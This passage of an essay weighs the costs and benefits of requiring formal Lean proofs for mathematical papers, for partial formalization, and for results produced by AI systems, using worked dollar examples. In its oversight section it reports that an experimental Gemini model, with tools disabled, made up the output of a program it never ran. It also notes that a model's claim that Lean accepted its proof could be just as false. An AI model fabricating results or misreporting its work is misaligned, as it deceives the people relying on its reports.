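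Formalization can also expose errors. While working on the prime number theorem, Kontorovich wrote formal statements of intermediate steps and gave them to AlphaProof, which tries to prove each statement and its negation at the same time. AlphaProof disproved "embarrassingly many" of them, usually because he had left out an assumption.

If a false theorem in a paper like the earlier example would cost other people $200,000, a 2% chance of error makes the expected harm $4,000. If an AI system writes the statements for $50 and a person reviews them for $216, requiring a formal proof pays off when it removes at least 7% of the expected harm. The requirement is less attractive when the library lacks the needed definitions, because even the statement may take thousands of lines.

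Another option is to formalize only the riskiest steps of the blueprint. In Buzzard's thread, Tao imagined papers whose authors formalize one intricate part of the argument. They would take the lemmas it needs as axioms and justify those lemmas in the traditional way. Riehl liked the idea and thought that formalizing the most delicate steps separately could free the informal text for higher-level ideas.

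Suppose that 6 of the paper's 30 pages carry 60% of the risk, and that formalizing them saves referees 8 of their 20 hours. At $200 per page, the sums are:

| Part formalized | Formal proof and review | Refereeing saved and harm avoided | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 pages | $6,216 | $5,080 | No |
| Riskiest 6 pages | $1,308 | $2,832 | Yes |
| Other 24 pages | $4,908 | $2,248 | No |

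For this paper, only the risky part is worth formalizing. That part is hard to identify in advance because errors also turn up in steps that authors considered routine.

Authors can also save money by assuming results from the literature, which AGMAI's recommendations allow if the mathematical community accepts those results. If this lowered the cost of formalizing the widely used paper on Lie groups from $1,409 to $200 per page, the formal proof would cost $6,000 instead of $42,270, well below the $21,080 benefit. But reviewers would have more to check, because a single false assumption could make every later theorem provable. Even with 20 extra hours of review, at $1,080, the requirement would still be worthwhile in this case.

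### Formal proof as oversight of AI systems

An AI developer could use the same kind of rule to oversee its own models. People would not have to trust the model or follow its reasoning, because the kernel checks the result. Riehl accepts that high standards for AI mathematics would slow progress in the near term, but expects them to improve reliability "in mathematics and beyond".

The developer would have to run the check itself. Kontorovich heard about an experimental version of Gemini that was asked a question about a curve and wrote a correct program for the mathematical software Sage to answer it. Someone had accidentally switched off the model's access to outside tools, so it never ran the program and instead made up the output, which was wrong. A model's report that Lean accepted its proof could be just as unreliable.

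A developer that requires a formal proof before announcing a result could lose priority to a rival that doesn't. In the Navier–Stokes project, formalization added about 19% to the time and probably a smaller percentage to the computing cost. At that rate, if two developers each need 100 hours to find the same result and only one requires a formal proof, the other could start 18 hours later and still announce first.

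In OpenAI's October release, a strict rule requiring formal proofs would have held back the roughly 38 results whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, as well as those with no Lean code. The losses would be much larger if the rule made models search for proofs directly in Lean in fields that Mathlib covers poorly.

A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. AGMAI addresses its recommendations to any AI lab whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. Developers can also recover part of the cost by training models on the formal proofs, which a computer can check automatically. The Leiden Declaration points out that developers who train models this way often assume that skill at proving theorems will carry over to general reasoning.

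**Claims with no agreed formal statement.** The figures from mathematics don't apply to most of what people ask AI systems to do. Suppose an AI agent rewrites a bank's payment software. A formal proof could show that no transfer changes the total amount of money in the accounts, but not that a transfer was what the customer wanted, because nobody has a formal definition of that.

Claims about software with a precise specification fall between these two cases. Bernstein cites John Harrison's HOL Light proof that a fast machine-language program correctly computes an encryption function. Stating the theorem required formal definitions of both the machine language and the mathematics. Developers could reasonably require such proofs for critical code, but each new kind of claim would need its own definitions, and someone would have to check them. The proof also covers only what the definitions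 describe, so the program can still fail if the actual chip behaves differently.

Even in mathematics, no general method exists for translating prose into formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't tell us how often translations fail in practice. Mathematicians can at least check a translation against shared definitions, whereas for a claim such as "this model will not deceive its users", people would first have to agree on what the words mean.

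Suppose an AI system's advice has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, for an expected harm of $10,000. Under the break-even rule, a formal proof would be worth up to $10,000 if all the risk came from faulty reasoning. But if faulty reasoning accounts for only 1 of the 10 percentage points, and the other 9 come from a formal statement that doesn't match the real situation, the proof is worth at most $1,000. Making formal proofs cheaper would not reduce the remaining $9,000 of expected harm.
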